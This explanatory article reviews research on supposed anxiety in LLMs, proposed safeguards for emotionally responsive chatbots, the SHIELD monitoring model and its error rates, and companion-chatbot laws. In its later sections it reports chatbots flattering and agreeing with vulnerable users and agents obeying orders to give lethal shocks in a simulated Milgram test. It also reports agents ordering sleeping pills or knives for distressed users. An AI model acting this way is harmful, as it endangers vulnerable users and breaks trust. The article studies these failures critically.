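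The two researchers repeated the experiment on these three models and on GPT-4o. In all four, the score rose after the trauma stories and fell after the relaxation texts, so the effect is not limited to one version of GPT-4. They did not run it on newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which they used elsewhere in the paper. Two results did not fit the predictions. The vacuum cleaner manual, which had also lowered the score somewhat in the original data, did not do so again. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the fall after relaxation was larger than any of the predictions, and it persisted over repeated runs. Schulz and Scheuber see this as a reason to examine that model's internals, not as evidence of anxiety.

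The scores are therefore no evidence that GPT-4 had an anxiety-like state. They don't rule one out either, since a model with such a state might give the same answers. The problem is common. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and none of those on models trained on text included a test that ruled out the simpler explanation. Two LLMs coded the studies for this review, and no human coder has checked their work.

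Similar doubts apply to a larger study by Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues. TU Dresden announced in 2026 that they had reproduced patterns of anxiety, sadness and stress in LLMs and regulated them with mindfulness techniques, and suggested that the models could become a new tool for psychotherapy research. But Schulz and Scheuber point out that the mindfulness text also cut the ratings by more than half in models that had received no upsetting scenario, which makes it hard to interpret the drop as relief.

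LLMs may still be useful for predicting how people will respond. Ben-Zion told Rogelberg that ChatGPT is a quick and cheap way to learn about human psychology. Schulz and Scheuber would accept testing a treatment on an LLM to predict how patients will react, provided that researchers check the predictions against real patients.

Other researchers have examined internal states more directly. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), they altered the internal activity of Llama and Qwen models to resemble pain or an emotion, then asked the models to report the change. In 98.7% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, the models chose the same answer as they did from the text alone. The experiments used small models and artificial states, not trauma stories. But if larger models are similar, answers to a questionnaire like the STAI-s would mostly reflect the text in the prompt, even if the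 model had an anxiety-like state.

Finding a representation of fear inside a model would not be enough to show that the model is afraid, either. As *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out, a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or to the user. A model that can follow the ambush story probably represents the narrator's fear in some form. According to the paper, evidence that the emotion is the system's own would have to include internal structure that tracks the system's history, beyond the concepts of emotion it learned from human writing.

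Marc-André Schulz has tried roughly this kind of experiment on learned helplessness, in which animals that could not escape shocks later fail to escape avoidable ones. He trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. In all sixteen pairs, the copy with control later learned a new task faster. Schulz and Scheuber still class this result as untested because nobody has checked whether a written description of the same history would have the same effect. In their review, they found no study in which a state described in psychiatric terms, such as anxiety, came purely from the consequences of the language model's own actions.

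## What does he want done about chatbots that respond to emotion?

Ben-Zion wants governments to require safeguards in chatbots that respond to users' feelings, because he doubts companies will do enough by choice. He made the case in a one-page *Nature* article on 3 July 2025, four months after the GPT-4 study. The University of Haifa lists it under a slightly longer title, *Why we need mandatory safeguards for emotionally responsive AI*. "Emotionally responsive AI" is his term for chatbots whose replies imitate feeling or react to the user's feelings. His examples are Replika and Character.AI, apps on which people chat with artificial versions of famous actors and science-fiction characters.

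The *Nature* article is about protecting the person using the chatbot, whereas the GPT-4 study had proposed relaxation texts as a way to steady the model. Ben-Zion had already told Marketplace in March 2025 that he was worried about a vulnerable person describing a trauma to a chatbot and getting harmful advice, not about ChatGPT's so-called anxiety. In Science Friday's *‘Tron: Ares’ And What Happens When AI Gets The Feels*, he conceded that it was perhaps "a bit controversial" to talk about an LLM's anxiety, and said the important thing was the emotion that chatbots induce in people. In a later interview, CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, however, he again described models entering "an anxiety-like state" that affects their later answers.

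### Why he thinks users are at risk

He starts from the premise that people respond to emotional cues even when they know the cues are artificial. Chatbots produce such cues fluently, so a lonely or distressed user may mistake them for care and trust what the chatbot says. He told CTech in July 2025 that users readily say they are talking to an algorithm but sometimes forget it, thanking it for good work and getting angry when it does badly.

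Experiments support the first part of this. According to PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, participants felt closest to a chatbot when it replied warmly, and its tone mattered more than how personal the conversation was. But feeling close to a chatbot isn't necessarily harmful, and there is less evidence that it leads to harm.

Ben-Zion attributes the harm to chatbots' tendency to please users. A therapist will at some point challenge a patient's delusion, while a chatbot may agree and elaborate on it. He thinks a chatbot can also agree with someone who says they have no reason to live. Chatbots do tend to agree with users. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after users complained of flattery. Ben-Zion blames the companies' wish to keep people talking, but training is another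 likely cause. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a model can learn to flatter even if nobody set out to prolong conversations.

It is unclear how often this does serious damage. Ben-Zion cites Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after an intense relationship with a Character.AI character. Ben-Zion told CTech that the character "ultimately convinced him", but his later research paper says only that the parents "alleged" the relationship was partly to blame. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the phrase "AI psychosis", used for delusions that appear or deepen with heavy chatbot use, is not a clinical diagnosis. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, considers the troubling cases rare and more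 likely in people who were already ill, although he says they also occur in people with no such history.

### The four safeguards

The first safeguard would require developers to remind users that the chatbot is not human, through both the wording of its replies and the design of the app, especially in emotional exchanges. This is easy to do, but if people respond to cues they know are artificial, as Ben-Zion assumes, another reminder may change little. People value an empathic reply less when they learn that a machine wrote it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, but users of a companion app know this from the start. A reminder could still help when they forget. Making the chatbot less warm might do more, but users would probably like it less.

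The second would require the chatbot to notice signs of severe distress and direct the person to help. A developer would need a program that screens users' messages, a threshold for how worrying a message must be before the program acts, and a list of working services in each country. The program would send crisis numbers to people complaining about an exam if the threshold were too low, and would miss people who hint at suicide without naming it if the threshold were too high.

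Under the third, Ben-Zion would bar chatbots from simulating romance or holding conversations about suicide, death or metaphysics. The ban on romance is at least clear, although it would remove much of what some companion apps offer. It could also hurt existing users if it came suddenly. In *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps*, De Freitas and Cohen (2025) list "ambiguous loss" among the risks of attachment to such apps, and some Replika users described something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play in 2023.

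A ban on discussing death seems too broad. It would exclude the bereaved and many of the people Ben-Zion studies, since someone who survived a fatal car crash can hardly describe it without mentioning death.

The fourth is oversight by auditors independent of the company. Ben-Zion told CTech he is not sure that anyone currently has responsibility or could take it. A therapist who hears a teenager talk of suicide will tell the parents, whereas a chatbot company prints a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen. He often compares chatbots with new drugs, which go through years of trials. The comparison is partly fair, but chatbots, unlike drugs, change after release. The flattering version of ChatGPT was an update to a product already in use. A single test before the product's first release would not have caught it, so auditors would have to return whenever the model changed.

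### An attempt to build one

Ben-Zion has also worked on a safeguard with Tobias Spiller and others in Zurich. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, a second LLM that checks each exchange and adds a warning if the chatbot's reply appears to encourage emotional dependence, cross personal boundaries, play out abuse or crime, use guilt to prolong the conversation, or discourage human relationships. SHIELD checks the chatbot's behaviour, not the user's distress, so it is closer to the third safeguard than the second.

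The team used LLMs to help write 100 test prompts and gave them to five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Ninety prompts concerned the five problems and ten were ordinary technical questions. One of the senior researchers, who has worked as a psychotherapist, judged the 498 usable conversations and found 64 inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of those, or 59%. It also flagged 22 of the acceptable conversations, or about 5%.

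The paper's headline result is a 50–79% reduction in concerning content, depending on the model. The researchers counted every flagged reply as removed, so this range is the 59% figure broken down by model. In the design they describe, however, the user apparently still sees the reply, with a warning attached. The study had no users, so it did not test whether the warning helps.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in the test. The researchers wrote many of their prompts to provoke bad replies, and 13% of the replies were bad. Suppose only 1% of replies were bad in everyday use. Out of 10,000 replies, SHIELD would correctly flag about 59 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 500 of the 9,900 good ones. Roughly nine in ten warnings would be wrong, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

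Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Only one person judged the conversations, and each consisted of a single prompt and reply, although the dependence they want to prevent develops over weeks or months. They also point out that their team was mostly male and European, and that there is no broad agreement on what is appropriate for an AI companion. Any regulator who tried to enforce the third safeguard would also face this lack of agreement.

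The paper is more useful as a sketch of how an audit might work. A regulator could require companies to show, on a standard test, that they cut inappropriate content by half while leaving 90% of acceptable replies alone. SHIELD passes that test overall but fails on replies from Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, where it left only 84% of the acceptable ones alone. The researchers kept the test prompts out of their public files so that future models could not train on them, and official auditors would need to do the same. They expect many companies that make companion chatbots to resist supervision, because it slows the conversation and their business often depends on engagement. This is the researchers' main reason for thinking regulation may be essential.

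Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* describes a proposal for a "Good Samaritan AI", an independent system that would watch for dangerous conversations and step in. Its proponents also want age verification and mandatory risk assessments before a product goes on sale.

### Should a chatbot end a conversation about suicide?

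In August 2025, *Nature* published Hadar Fisher's response, *Emotional AI is here*, which called for people to "shape it, not shun it" (Fisher, 2025). Ben-Zion would mostly agree. He told Marketplace that chatbots could help decide which patients need attention first when therapists are scarce, and told CTech that they "could be amazing" with proper supervision and a real person behind the scenes. In 2022, he had proposed much the same role for robots.

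Some of his suggestions, however, come close to shunning. He told CTech that a chatbot should end the conversation immediately when a user brings up suicide, and point the person to professional help. He also suggested, as a theoretical option, that it could do the same whenever a prompt is about psychological counselling.

The clinical worry is that ending the conversation would leave people alone at the worst moment. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a survey by Dorit Hadar Shoval in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or similar help. Among those in severe distress, almost half had. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes part of the demand to a shortage of therapists and patients' lack of insurance. Ben-Zion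 gives the example of someone who can't sleep at two in the morning, when no therapist is available. If the chatbot stops replying after displaying a phone number, that person may not call it.

An opinion article in Undark (2025) favours a gentler approach than ending the conversation, in which the chatbot calms the exchange and guides the person towards human support. This fits the second safeguard equally well and seems the better default. But a chatbot that keeps talking can also keep agreeing, and a long conversation may have made things worse in the first place. A sensible compromise would be for the chatbot to stop discussing methods and end any role-play, but keep replying until the person has reached someone. Choosing properly between these designs would require a trial that tracked what users did next.

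### What the law requires

By the end of 2026, laws in some places covered parts of the first two safeguards and much less of the others. The main examples are New York's law on AI companions (in force since November 2025), California's SB 243 (since January 2026), and the EU's AI Act, whose disclosure rule took effect in August 2026.

| Safeguard | New York | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | At the start, then at least every three hours | When a reasonable person might be misled; every three hours for known minors | At first contact, unless it is obvious |
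| Distress | A procedure for detecting suicidal talk and referring users to crisis services | A published procedure that includes referral to crisis services | No specific duty |
| Limits | None on romance or death | Measures against sexual content for known minors | A ban on manipulation that causes significant harm |
| Oversight | Enforcement by the attorney general | Annual reports to the state from July 2027; users can sue | Enforcement by national authorities |

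Neither state law requires chatbots to end a conversation or undergo the independent audits that Ben-Zion wants. The three-hour rule applies regardless of what is being said, whereas he wants reminders in emotional exchanges. Illinois went further in one respect in 2025 by reserving therapy for licensed professionals. But according to Undark, it is unclear how that law treats people who confide in an ordinary chatbot during the day, the use that most concerns Ben-Zion.

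Some critics would go further than Ben-Zion. A contributor to *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a federal ban on emotionally immersive companions for minors, such as the proposed GUARD Act, should be only a start. Ben-Zion also worries about teenagers, but his four safeguards would apply to users of any age.

### From advice to action

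He has since extended his demands to AI agents, which can talk and also carry out tasks such as buying things. In the later CTech interview, he described a digital version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure tells a participant to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. He and his colleagues ran it 80 times with agents built on ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi. In 79% of runs, the agent continued to the final, supposedly lethal shock, compared with 65% of Milgram's human participants. Afterwards, the agents rated the stronger shocks as less moral.

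Ben-Zion concludes that safety testing should be mandatory before agents perform real tasks. This experiment is weak support for that conclusion, though it may be right. Milgram's study is famous, so it was very probably described in the models' training data, and the models may have been re-enacting it. When an agent refused on the grounds that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human, which makes the exercise look even more like role-play.

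In another study he described, a person tells an agent that they are depressed or feel worthless, and the agent replies supportively. After some unrelated conversation, the person asks it to order 20 packs of sleeping pills or a large knife. According to Ben-Zion, the agent often places the order, and the earlier distress makes it significantly more likely to comply with risky requests. A safeguard that checks each message separately could miss the danger, because the request may look harmless on its own. The agent would have to take the earlier warning signs into account for the rest of the conversation, and perhaps in later ones.
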